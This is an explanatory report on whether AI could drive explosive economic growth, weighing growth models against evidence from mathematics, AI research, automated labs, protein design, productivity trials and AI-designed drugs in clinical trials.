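Long-run growth depends on whether there are some tasks that people will always do. If people always do 3% of tasks, the other 97% eventually become so cheap that almost all income goes to the people doing that 3%. The economy can then grow only as fast as those people improve at their work, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. If every task is eventually automated, growth explodes in the computer case. But if automation continues at its past pace, the difference won't be visible for about 75 years, so nobody could learn the answer from growth figures in time for it to be of much use.

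### How close the slow case is to an explosion

Jones and Tonetti summarise the feedback in a single number, Φ, which is the percentage by which output eventually rises when research input rises by 1%. Research receives a fixed share of output, so if Φ is above 1, each increase in research pays for a larger one and growth explodes. In terms of things that can be measured,

Φ ≈ (g + x/(1 − σ)) ÷ G,

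where g is the yearly improvement in people's own productivity, x is the automation rate and G is the growth of the whole economy. With g at 0.5%, x at 1.7%, σ at 0.3 and G at 3%, the formula gives just under 1. The exact value in the simulation is 0.95. For the computer industry, where x is about 4%, it gives roughly 2.

The slow simulation is therefore only just below the threshold. With the other numbers unchanged, an automation rate of about 1.8% instead of 1.7% would eventually cause an explosion, and economists can't measure the past automation rate that precisely. Even below the threshold, the long-run growth rate is 19% a year, faster than any large economy has ever sustained, though the economy takes more than a century to approach it.

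Crossing the threshold also doesn't guarantee rapid growth in the next few decades, because growth speeds up quickly only when Φ is well above 1. Even when Φ is 2, the explosion takes about 40 years. The century of progress in a decade that optimists hope for would require an automation rate many times higher than any that Jones and Tonetti found in the past.

Charles Jones nonetheless writes in the abstract of the related paper that it is "distinctly possible" that growth will accelerate. Growth in the United States has averaged roughly 2% a year for about 150 years. Electricity, engines, antibiotics and computers all arrived during that time without changing the average, and Jones thinks they may have kept growth from slowing.

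### Feedback between fields of research

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds much faster growth by dividing research into sectors instead of assuming a single stock of ideas. The sectors form an innovation network, in which progress in one sector makes research in others more productive. For example, better software can help engineers design chips, and better chips run more software.

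The network has two feedback loops. In the technological loop, discoveries in one sector speed up research in another, whose discoveries then speed up research in the first. In the economic loop, higher output funds more research in every sector. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

Software and chip research could together sustain an explosion even if neither could alone. Suppose AI does all the research in both fields, and each doubling of research effort makes software 1.5 times as efficient and computing 1.5 times as cheap. Progress in only one field would yield 1.5 times as much AI labour for the next round, which is less than the doubling needed to sustain the explosion. Progress in both would yield 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 times as much, which is more than enough. The margin is wider if the extra output also buys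 more computers.

So even if biotechnology, energy or materials ran into steep diminishing returns in its own research, it could still speed up for a long time by drawing on other fields that were accelerating. This fits Singh and colleagues' conclusion from patents that fields gain more from advances elsewhere than from their own effort.

In the best-known simulation by Davidson and colleagues, which they fit to recent trends in AI, machines do all software research and 5% of research in every other sector, and a singularity follows within six years. So small a share can add much only if plentiful machine work makes up for scarce human work, which depends on σ. When σ is 1, a million times as much automated work in a sector where machines do 5% of the research doubles that sector's total research, and further gains have no ceiling. When σ is 0.5, even an infinite amount of automated work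 would raise the total by only about 5%, by Jones and Tonetti's formula, and the feedback through that sector would be very weak.

Davidson and colleagues answer the bottleneck objection by letting machines take over more tasks over time, rather than relying on a permanent 5%. They find that growth still explodes if this happens fast enough. Tasks that only people can do limit growth, but the limit keeps rising if those tasks are automated quickly. Jones and Tonetti would agree with this logic, since growth also explodes in their model when automation is fast, but the two teams disagree about how fast automation will be.

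Ord also objects that all models of this kind treat feedback as continuous, so that each discovery helps the next one immediately. Each round of feedback actually takes some time, which Ord calls the generation time. If that time has a minimum, growth can be extremely fast but must stay finite, so it can never reach a singularity. For example, if each round took two years and made research a thousand times more productive, research would be a billion times more productive after six years.

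New software may take weeks to write and test, but a chip factory or a power station takes years to build. The software loop can therefore speed up much further than the hardware and energy loops, and a six-year simulation leaves time for only one or two generations of factories. Ord also doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. A more sensible reading of the result by Davidson and colleagues is that progress in their model accelerates until, within six years, it meets some limit that the equations leave out.

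Nor does faster-than-exponential growth have to end in a singularity, even with no minimum generation time. Ord gives the example of a quantity A whose growth follows

dA/dt = A·log A.

A's percentage growth rate rises forever, yet A stays finite at every date. Most economic models cannot produce this case because they make growth depend on A raised to some power, which means any growth faster than exponential leads to a singularity. Some of the most dramatic results therefore come partly from the economists' choice of formula.

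### How fast machines take over tasks

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between AI executives and economists to weak links. This explanation is correct but incomplete, and it overstates how decisive σ is. The clearest evidence comes from a model of AI research in Tadepalli (2026), *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published on October 27, 2026. Tadepalli keeps weak links in the model and asks whether AI research could still accelerate itself with a fixed number of people and computers.

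Tadepalli distinguishes between capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, which is how much useful work AI gets out of each unit of computing power on those tasks. Both have to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI gets much better at the tasks it can already do, but progress is still limited by how fast people do the rest. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of computers is spread over more and more tasks, so each task gets little computing power.

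The capability condition is almost the same as Jones and Tonetti's threshold. The share of tasks that only people can do has to shrink more than (1 − σ) times as fast as research effort grows. For the American economy, with σ at 0.3 and growth of 3% a year, this share has to fall by about 1.8% a year, after allowing for people's own improvement; Jones and Tonetti estimate 1.7%.

The human-only share would have to fall faster in AI research, by about 45% a year with the same σ, because research staff at leading AI companies have more than doubled every year since late 2022. Tadepalli's central figures imply that better software alone would reduce the share by about 69% a year. Even if σ were zero, so that one task could not replace another at all, the required fall would be about 58% a year, still less than the 69% those figures imply.

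The 69% comes from tests by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. METR measures task length by how long a skilled person needs, and finds the length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. Since 2023 this length has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. The lengths of METR's own tasks suggest that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work it could not do before.

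That last step is the weakest. It assumes that AI research is divided between long and short tasks in the same proportions as METR's 96 test tasks, and that a task's length determines how hard it is for AI. A two-day negotiation between teams may be harder to hand over to AI than a two-week programming job. The tests also cover software and research, not nursing or construction. So the estimates of 69% and 1.7% could both be about right for the work they describe, and much of the disagreement is over which applies better to a laboratory or a factory.

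It is less clear whether efficiency gains would compound. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just above the factor of two below which progress could slow down. When Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the published ranges, AI research accelerated itself in 49% of runs. This figure is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges are rough and the model leaves out the computing power needed to train AI and run experiments. The runs do show that the rate of efficiency progress would be worth measuring, since knowing it would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with only 2% for σ.

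This changes the older argument, in which σ seemed to determine almost the whole outcome. It does when the set of tasks that machines can do is fixed, as in the table of infinite gains. Once that set grows quickly, σ mainly affects how quickly it has to grow. But an explosion in AI research would not by itself cause one in biology or energy, which also depend on trials and construction.

### Assumptions about the remaining tasks

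The models also differ on whether weak links attract the effort needed to remove them. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines improve at a task by gathering data from doing it. When tasks depend strongly on one another, firms send more machines to the tasks with the least data, because those tasks hold back everything else, and the machines improve there. Machines keep taking over more tasks, and this outweighs the drag from the slow ones. The result is only theoretical, and the mechanism would not help with a task for which data come slowly however much firms spend, such as learning how a drug affects people over twenty years.

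The two camps disagree more about robots than about any model parameter. Jones and Tonetti think people seem likely to keep some work for at least several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects general-purpose robots to match typical human workers by about 2030, and growth to reach at least 30% a year by 2040. Charles Jones's fast simulation reaches only 13% by then, and Bayesian Investor attributes the gap to automation happening earlier than Jones assumes.

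Bayesian Investor makes a good point that if people are no longer the slowest part of production, a low σ no longer ties growth to the slow improvement of human workers. The remaining weak links would be things such as energy. The forecast about robots has much weaker support. It is based on extending the rapid progress in METR's software tests to physical work, and on a few demonstrations of dexterous robots. Charles Jones points out in the slides that self-driving cars have taken more than 20 years since an early US government race in 2005, even though driving is only one physical task and a well-funded one.

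Bayesian Investor also objects that Jones and Tonetti work with a fixed list of tasks. In their model, every task is one that people have always done and still need done, such as tilling the soil. Firms can change how they do it, moving from an ox to a satellite-guided tractor, but they cannot drop it. Farmers do still till most fields, but the car removed the work of feeding and stabling horses instead of mechanising it. If AI lets firms redesign production to avoid the hardest human tasks, a model with a fixed list will underestimate growth. Amodei's hope of replacing animal experiments depends on such a redesign.

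The later version of Jones and Tonetti's paper that Bayesian Investor discusses uses a lower σ (0.2) and a slightly higher automation rate (about 2%). If nothing else changed, these revisions would cancel out and leave Φ at about 1. This is another sign that the historical record doesn't clearly show which side of the threshold the economy is on.

Economists can estimate σ from past data, though mostly for whole firms and industries, not for research. Companies could measure the automation rate directly by listing their tasks and recording who or what does each one. Tadepalli notes that Anthropic has started to do this for its own research by sorting the work into 378 categories and rating how much AI does in each. Anthropic has published only the totals. Published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, and AI companies hold the data that would narrow that range.

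Nobody can yet measure whether some tasks will always need people. The best early sign may be the share of national income that goes to the owners of machines and other capital. This share starts at about 38% in the May simulations. It rises towards 100% if machines are on course to do every task, falls towards zero if people permanently keep some essential tasks, and stays roughly the same if the human share of tasks keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Moore's Law Everywhere finds that these three paths separate within a few decades.

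## Tests of how much AI speeds up research today

The economic models depend on how much research AI can take over, and the most striking evidence so far comes from mathematics, because it needs no laboratory. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026), so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. OpenAI estimates that each result took as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, a premium subscription (Chen, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, 2026).

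The models had been much weaker in February, when a group of mathematicians published First Proof, a test for AI made up of ten questions from their own research. OpenAI estimated that a model still in training solved at least five, with limited human supervision. In August an internal version of its next model produced new results on ten open problems. The text it generated to find them would have cost about $2,000 in total at the company's prices, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. OpenAI started work on the Navier–Stokes proof on September 1 and announced it on September 8, Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports. The announcement raised questions about unpublished research by outside mathematicians, so the result may have taken more work than a week of computing.

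Theoretical physics has similar examples. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) describes how one OpenAI model conjectured, and another proved, a formula for the scattering of gluons, the particles that bind quarks together. But a single success doesn't show how often the models succeed, and OpenAI called its earlier collection of scientific case studies curated, not systematic. The October release is more informative because we know how many problems the model tried.

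### Why mathematics can move so fast

Many of the October results came with code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. The Xena Project, which promotes Lean among mathematicians, put the share at about 45% in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A person still has to confirm that the code states the intended problem. OpenAI warned that results without such code might contain errors, and it withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error.

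Failed attempts use few resources when computers can check the results quickly. The model made no reported progress on about 3,600 of its problems, but those attempts used only computing time. A chemist with 3,600 failed compounds would have had to make and test each one. In mathematics, AI can also use the result of one attempt to start the next within minutes, whereas a biologist may wait weeks for cells to grow. Tomašev and colleagues therefore expect scientific progress to become "highly jagged", with faster progress in fields where computers can check the results.

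Like medicine, mathematics has no single unit of progress, so nobody can say how many years of ordinary work the 372 results represent.

### AI research at OpenAI

AI research is a second field in which most work happens on computers, and OpenAI has published measurements of its own staff. Its *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish a task without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures.

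| Research task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate also varied by type of work: from August to mid-October, it was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign to agents. If they learned to assign the tasks agents do well, the success rate would rise even if the agents had not improved.

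These percentages are not speed-ups. If agents instantly did 46% of all the work and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go about 1.9 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. The real figure could be lower, because people spend time assigning tasks and checking results, or higher, because agents work at night and in parallel.

In a survey for the same OpenAI study, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the best coding agents. If a team's output is proportional to its staff, doing equally well with 60% of the people means each person produces about 1.7 times as much. If each extra person adds less than the last, as MacAskill and Moorhouse assume, the gain is about 1.5 times. These estimates are rough, because the question was hypothetical and people judge their own productivity badly, but they suggest a gain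 well short of tenfold in the field where AI has the greatest advantages.

OpenAI has reported larger numbers, but they measure activity. Its agents ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour days for every human working day, a figure that counts running time rather than discoveries (Popular AI, 2026, *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*). Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August. But available computing power had grown substantially too (eWeek, *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*), so it is hard to tell how many of the extra experiments came from agents. High-level planning was only a small part of what the agents did, and OpenAI still describes humans as "central to AI development" (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

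However, unaided success on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months. Writing for METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are becoming harder to measure. A speed-up of 1.5 or 1.7 describes autumn 2026 and may soon be out of date.

### Self-driving laboratories against conventional search

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. Researchers have compared such laboratories with conventional search for years, usually with a measure called the acceleration factor:

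acceleration factor = experiments the reference method needs ÷ experiments the software needs,

where both have to reach the same result, such as a given strength or yield. Adesiji, Brown and colleagues (2025) collected published values in *Benchmarking self-driving labs* and found a median of 6. The factor tended to rise with the number of variables. If a recipe has two ingredients at ten possible levels each, there are only 100 combinations and even a blind search gets close to the best. With six ingredients there are a million, and software that learns from each result has much more to gain.

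The measured speedup depends heavily on which method AI is compared with. Gongora and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian experimental autonomous researcher for mechanical design*, used a robot to print and crush small plastic structures to find the toughest. Their software needed almost 60 times fewer experiments than testing a regular grid of designs. Few engineers would search that way, since they would drop the weak designs early.

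Shields and colleagues (2021) made a fairer comparison in *Bayesian reaction optimization as a tool for chemical synthesis*. They measured the yield of one reaction under many conditions and turned the results into a game in which 50 expert chemists and the team's software each chose which conditions to try next. The chemists made better first choices, but the software soon overtook them and found good conditions more reliably, though its advantage was much smaller than 60-fold.

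Robots can also run each experiment faster. In *Flow-driven data intensification to accelerate autonomous inorganic materials discovery*, Delgado-Licona and colleagues (2025) measured a chemical mixture continuously as its composition changed, instead of waiting for each reaction to settle. They collected at least ten times as much data as earlier laboratories of the same type. If a laboratory needs one-sixth as many experiments and runs ten times as many a day, it finishes the search in one-sixtieth of the time.

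That figure applies only to the search. Before the search starts, somebody has to decide which ingredients to vary and what to measure, and build a machine that can do both. If the search takes six months of a five-year project, finishing it 60 times sooner still leaves about four and a half years of work.

### Language models at the laboratory bench

Language models can suggest changes that nobody listed in advance, whereas optimisation software can only adjust the settings it is given. Since late 2025, several groups have tested whether the models' suggestions work.

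*Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research* (2025), by OpenAI and the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio, tested whether GPT-5 could improve a standard method of cloning, in which scientists join pieces of DNA and put them into bacteria to be copied. GPT-5 proposed changes, and people carried them out and gave it the results for another round. The final protocol produced 79 times as many successful clones as the standard protocol from the same amount of DNA. However, no human team had the same number of rounds to improve the standard protocol. A 79-fold gain in yield also doesn't make a project 79 times faster, because the standard method usually gives enough clones for routine work and the bacteria still have to grow overnight.

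In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory to find cheaper ways of making proteins in a mixture taken from broken-up cells. Over six rounds the laboratory tested about 36,000 mixtures, and the cost per gram fell 40%, from $698, the best earlier result by human experts, to $422. The robots ran far more tests than most laboratories could afford, so the result reflects the contributions of both the model and the equipment. A second team using the same robots with ordinary optimisation software would have separated the two contributions.

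A randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave a less encouraging result. It assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt a series of standard biology procedures in a real laboratory, with help from either language models or only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, a difference easily explained by chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and a later analysis estimated a typical improvement of about 1.4-fold, though the uncertainty range includes no benefit.

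Novices gain much more from AI on computer-based tasks than in the laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on biology questions as those without it. The two trials used different tasks and models, so their results can only be compared roughly. Still, the gap suggests that much of laboratory skill lies in handling cells and noticing when something looks wrong, which are hard to teach in writing. Robots would avoid that problem for the procedures they can perform.

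### Two days of design, three weeks of testing

The largest public test of an AI agent in biology so far is Anthropic's August 2026 experiment in designing binders, small proteins that stick to a chosen target protein. Many drugs work by binding to a target, so finding a binder is an early step towards some medicines. For *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, Shanehsazzadeh (2026) gave two Claude models the names of 16 targets, a computing budget and a 16,000-word guide to running a design project. The models worked in sessions of 24 or 48 hours, and no person took part in the design decisions. The models read about each target, chose where a binder should attach, installed public design software and ranked 30 designs per target.

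Two outside laboratories then made and tested the proteins without knowing which model had designed each one or how the model had ranked it. One target clumped together and gave no usable data. For the other 15 targets, 354 of the 1,320 designs bound (27%), and the models found at least one binder for 14 of them. Of the designs the models had ranked first, 49% bound. The models also produced 12 binders for TNFα, a protein involved in inflammation, for which several earlier design efforts had found none.

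For comparison, Shanehsazzadeh used entries from open competitions in which teams of experts and amateurs had designed binders for six of the same targets. One of the two laboratories had also tested those entries.

| Target | Claude's designs that bound | Competition entries that bound | Competition material on Claude's reading list |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREM2 | 72 of 90 (80%) | 36 of 94 (38%) | Yes |
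| RBX1 | 28 of 90 (31%) | 9 of 245 (4%) | Yes |
| Latent GDF-8 | 14 of 60 (23%) | 6 of 100 (6%) | No |
| Nipah virus protein G | 19 of 90 (21%) | 69 of 666 (10%) | Yes |
| EGFR | 10 of 90 (11%) | 20 of 284 (7%) | Yes |
| 15-PGDH | 1 of 30 (3%) | 1 of 106 (1%) | No |

Claude's success rate was clearly higher for the first four targets, while the differences for EGFR and 15-PGDH could be due to chance. The comparison is weaker because, as the last column shows, the models could read about what had worked in the competition for three of the four clear wins, and the fourth, latent GDF-8, came from a test run without the usual control samples. The choice of comparison group also matters. For TREM2, nine of the ten designs from a separate automated project had bound, which is about as good as the ten top-ranked designs from each of Claude's sessions.

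Adaptyv Bio, one of the two laboratories, described the models as matching or exceeding human experts on many tasks. Shanehsazzadeh is more cautious because nobody gave human experts the same software, budget and targets. The experiment shows that an agent can supply expertise to laboratories that have none, which is valuable, but it doesn't measure how much time or money an expert would have saved by using one.

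Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* says that experts generally need days, and often weeks, to run the design software. Twist Bioscience's *Anthropic designed. Twist delivered* says that the second laboratory returned its data in under 21 days. If an expert would have taken two weeks, we estimate that a cycle of design and testing falls from about 35 days to 23, making it 1.5 times as fast. Instant design would raise that only to 1.7 times. The gain in the amount of work is larger, because one operator could supervise a session that covered 14 targets at once.

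More computing power helped less than proportionally. One model attempted 13 targets both in sessions devoted to a single target and in sessions covering several. The single-target sessions had 2.8 times the computing budget per target and produced 1.4 times as many binders. The model also had less to keep track of in those sessions, so the gain may not all come from the larger budget.

The failures are relevant to Scannell and Bosley's argument that drug research depends on tests that predict results well. None of the 90 designs bound a bacterial protein called MBP, and only three of 90 bound an artificial protein called BBF-14. Yet the software had scored these designs almost as highly as the successful ones for other targets. The scores helped researchers choose among designs for one target but were little help in predicting that nearly all the designs for a target would fail, so researchers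 still had to find that out in the laboratory.

The 354 binders are also far from being cures. DeepTech's *AI治病，走到哪一步了？* (2026), a Chinese review of AI in medicine, points out that a binder might do nothing useful in the body or never reach its target. Drugs in human trials face much harder tests.

### Researchers with and without AI

Randomised trials are the best way to find out whether AI makes experienced people faster, because in other comparisons AI users may be faster only because more capable people adopt it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports one such trial, run by METR. Sixteen programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, with each task randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster,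 and afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster.

METR (2025) later gave an AI agent 18 tasks from two of the same projects. The tasks had taken people 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed the automatic tests on 38% of them, but none of its solutions was ready to use without further work. The code often lacked documentation or tests of its own. Benchmarks scored only by automatic tests may therefore overstate how much work AI saves.

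Those results apply to the models of early 2025. When METR repeated the trial with newer tools, returning programmers finished about 18% faster with AI and new recruits about 4% faster, though neither result ruled out a slowdown. The trial had also become difficult to run, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back the tasks where they expected it to help most. It therefore probably underestimated the benefit.

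*Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility in Quantitative Social Science* (Brodeur et al., 2025) is a more direct test. It randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, which tried to reproduce the results of published studies. Teams with an AI assistant succeeded about as often as teams without one and found fewer serious errors. Teams that left most of the work to AI did much worse. The AI models in this study are also old, and an agent from late 2026 would probably do far better.

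### A study that MIT disavowed

None of these trials followed professional laboratory scientists for long enough to see whether AI led to new products. For a few months, one paper seemed to have done so. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described a large American company that had given 1,018 scientists an AI tool for inventing materials, with teams receiving it in random order. Scientists with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product prototypes.

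The paper attracted wide attention, and two prominent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised it. In January 2025 a computer scientist with experience in materials research told them of doubts about whether the laboratory and its data were as described. They took the matter to the university, which reviewed it confidentially. In May 2025 MIT said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. Toner-Rodgers had left the university by then.

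The 44% figure should no longer count as evidence for or against the claim that AI speeds up research. It spread quickly partly because the paper appeared to combine random assignment, experienced scientists and results that included products as well as ideas, and economists had almost nothing else like it. The reported effects were also large enough to be interesting but small enough to be believable, so readers had little reason to ask how one student had obtained such detailed records from a private company.

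### What AlphaFold changed

AlphaFold has been in use long enough for researchers to look for effects on later work. The Innovation Growth Lab (2025), a research group that studies innovation policy, reported in *AI in science* that scientists who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimentally determined protein structures to public databases. These structures were also less similar to known ones.

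One reason AlphaFold's predictions led to more experiments is that they help scientists interpret X-ray data. X-rays produce a pattern of spots rather than a picture of the protein, and scientists often need a rough model of the protein, which AlphaFold supplies, to work out the structure from the pattern. However, scientists chose for themselves whether to use AlphaFold, so some of the 40% may reflect the energy or funding of the laboratories that adopted it first.

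AlphaFold's predictions have not replaced the experiments. Terwilliger and colleagues compared the two in a 2023 paper, and its title calls the predictions "valuable hypotheses". Even predictions with high confidence scores sometimes had parts in the wrong position, and a small error can matter a great deal to a chemist trying to fit a drug into a pocket on the protein's surface.

Newer software has improved on AlphaFold at some tasks. Before the protein design experiment, Shanehsazzadeh tested several programs on 3,532 earlier designs, 391 of which had bound. On a scale where 1 means that every binder ranks above every failure, AlphaFold 3 scored 0.55 and a combination of three newer models scored 0.66. This is useful progress in choosing which designs to test, and anyone can download the programs.

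A 40% gain in one kind of output is large for a research tool, but far less than a tenfold gain. It also applies to a step that drug companies had already made much cheaper without reversing Eroom's law.

### From a faster task to a faster field

Even an accurately measured gain for one laboratory may overstate the gain for its field. Suppose two laboratories are looking for the same protein structure, and AI lets one of them finish six months before the other. That laboratory gets credit for a discovery the other would otherwise have made. The field has the structure six months sooner, but a study comparing users of AI with non-users would count an extra discovery.

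Hao and colleagues (2026) found signs of a related problem in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, which analyses 41 million papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but research using AI collectively covered a nearly 5% narrower range of topics. Prolific scientists may be more likely to adopt AI, so AI may not account for all of the difference in output. The narrowing could be harmless if the chosen topics are the most promising. It could also mean that scientists are crowding into areas with plenty of data and giving less attention to subjects such as poorly understood diseases.

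Studies of single tasks can also understate how much AI speeds up research. They usually add AI to an existing way of working, but the biggest gains from earlier technologies often came after people reorganised the work. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and productivity rose much more once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor. A laboratory built around AI might test designs for dozens of targets every week and send each result straight back to the model. To measure how such laboratories affect a field, researchers would have to compare whole programmes over several years, including failed projects.

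## Disease and the record of AI-designed medicines in human trials

Medicine offers a direct test of whether faster research reaches the public, because companies have been testing AI-designed drugs in people for several years. As of autumn 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. A few of these drugs, and a personalised cancer vaccine that relies partly on machine learning, are in the last stage of human trials or have finished it.

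### From target to approval

A drug programme starts with a target, usually a protein involved in the disease. Chemists look for molecules that act on the target, then improve the best ones and test them in animals. Phase 1 trials give the drug to 20 to 100 people to find a safe dose. Phase 2 trials give it to up to several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. Phase 3 trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment, usually in 300 to 3,000 patients. The company then applies to a regulator for approval.

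In 2010, Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly published widely used estimates for each stage of drug development in "How to improve R&D productivity". The estimates start once a company has chosen its target, and the costs are in 2008 dollars.

| Stage | Years | Cost per attempt ($ million) | Share that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding molecules that act on the target | 1 | 1 | 80% |
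| Improving the promising ones | 1.5 | 2.5 | 75% |
| Refining one into a drug candidate | 2 | 10 | 85% |
| Animal tests | 1 | 5 | 69% |
| Phase 1 | 1.5 | 15 | 54% |
| Phase 2 | 2.5 | 40 | 34% |
| Phase 3 | 2.5 | 150 | 70% |
| Regulatory review | 1.5 | 40 | 91% |

On these figures, about one in nine drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. More recent figures are worse. An OpenAI policy paper gives a success rate of 7.9% and a median of 8.3 years for clinical development. The average length of clinical development rose from 83 months in 2008–2013 to 90 months in 2014–2018. According to a review cited by DeepTech, 40 to 50% of failures occur because the drug does not work well enough and about 30% because it is too toxic.

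### If discovery took no time

AI mainly speeds up the stages before human trials, by suggesting targets and designing molecules. It also helps companies draft regulatory documents, choose hospitals and match patients to trials. Teslo's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* describes these as marginal improvements.

If AI found and refined every molecule instantly, but animal tests, trials and review took as long as before, the 13.5 years in the table would fall by 4.5, and a drug would reach patients 1.5 times as fast. A more generous calculation from OpenAI's figures, which put the whole path at 12 to 15 years, assumes that everything before human trials takes no time. That would leave 8.3 years, and a drug would reach patients 1.4 to 1.8 times as fast.

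Paul and colleagues' figures imply a cost of $873 million for each approved drug, before counting the cost of tying up money for years. Free discovery would save about a quarter of that. Doubling the phase 2 pass rate to 68% would save about a third, because companies would pay for half as many candidates through the end of phase 2. In a more detailed model described in Timmerman Report's *AI in Drug R&D* (2026), the greatest benefit also came from better clinical success, especially around phase 2. Yet most AI work focuses on the early stages, where data are plentiful.

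More drug candidates could even lengthen the queue for trials, as Pearlman (2026) argues in *The Power of the Gatekeeper*. Century of Bio's *AI Versus Eroom's Law* recounts how a drug company turned down a promising drug candidate from a university because it already had more good drugs than it could afford to test.

The drug rentosertib shows that development can start quickly and still take a long time. Insilico Medicine began the project in 2019, using AI both to choose the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. It had a candidate ready for animal testing in about 18 months. The first phase 3 patient took the drug in September 2026, and the trial registry expects the main results in October 2029. A lead investigator told reporters that approval might come three to four years after phase 3 began, if all goes well. Development would then have taken 10 to 11 years, two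 or three fewer than the standard estimate.

### Success rates so far

Nobody has an exact count of AI-discovered drugs, because companies use the label for anything from a new molecule to a new use for an old one. In the 2024 paper "How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?", Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found that 75 had entered human trials by 2023, and 67 were still in trials that year. More have entered trials since. The table compares results for the drugs in the paper with industry-wide averages from the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a trade group.

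| Phase | AI-discovered drugs that passed, to 2023 | All drugs, 2011–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 21 of 24 (88%) | 52% |
| Phase 2 | 4 of 10 (40%) | 29% |
| Phase 3 | none had finished | 58% |

If AI-discovered drugs kept these rates and then did as well as other drugs in phase 3 and regulatory review, about 18% of those entering trials would reach patients, more than twice the industry average. But there are only ten phase 2 results, so the true phase 2 pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. Phase 1 mostly tests safety, and passing it depends partly on the company's decision to continue. A young company with one drug and money to spend may continue where a large one would stop. Some AI-discovered drugs also act on targets that other drugs had already shown to be safe. Bilodeau (2026) also warns in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that the phase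 1 advantage may not last.

### Individual drugs

Rentosertib is being tested as a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. In a 12-week phase 2 trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 on placebo. Each group had fewer than 20 patients, 16 people dropped out, and the uncertainty ranges for the two averages overlapped. The phase 3 trial will follow about 320 patients in China for a year.

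Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, is the closest to approval. In two phase 3 trials, 69 to 71% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13% on placebo. It also beat a rival pill that acts on the same protein (Taylor, *Takeda’s TYK2 inhibitor beats Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in phase 3 psoriasis showdown*, 2026). The FDA should decide in mid-March 2027 (pharmaphorum, *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1*, 2026).

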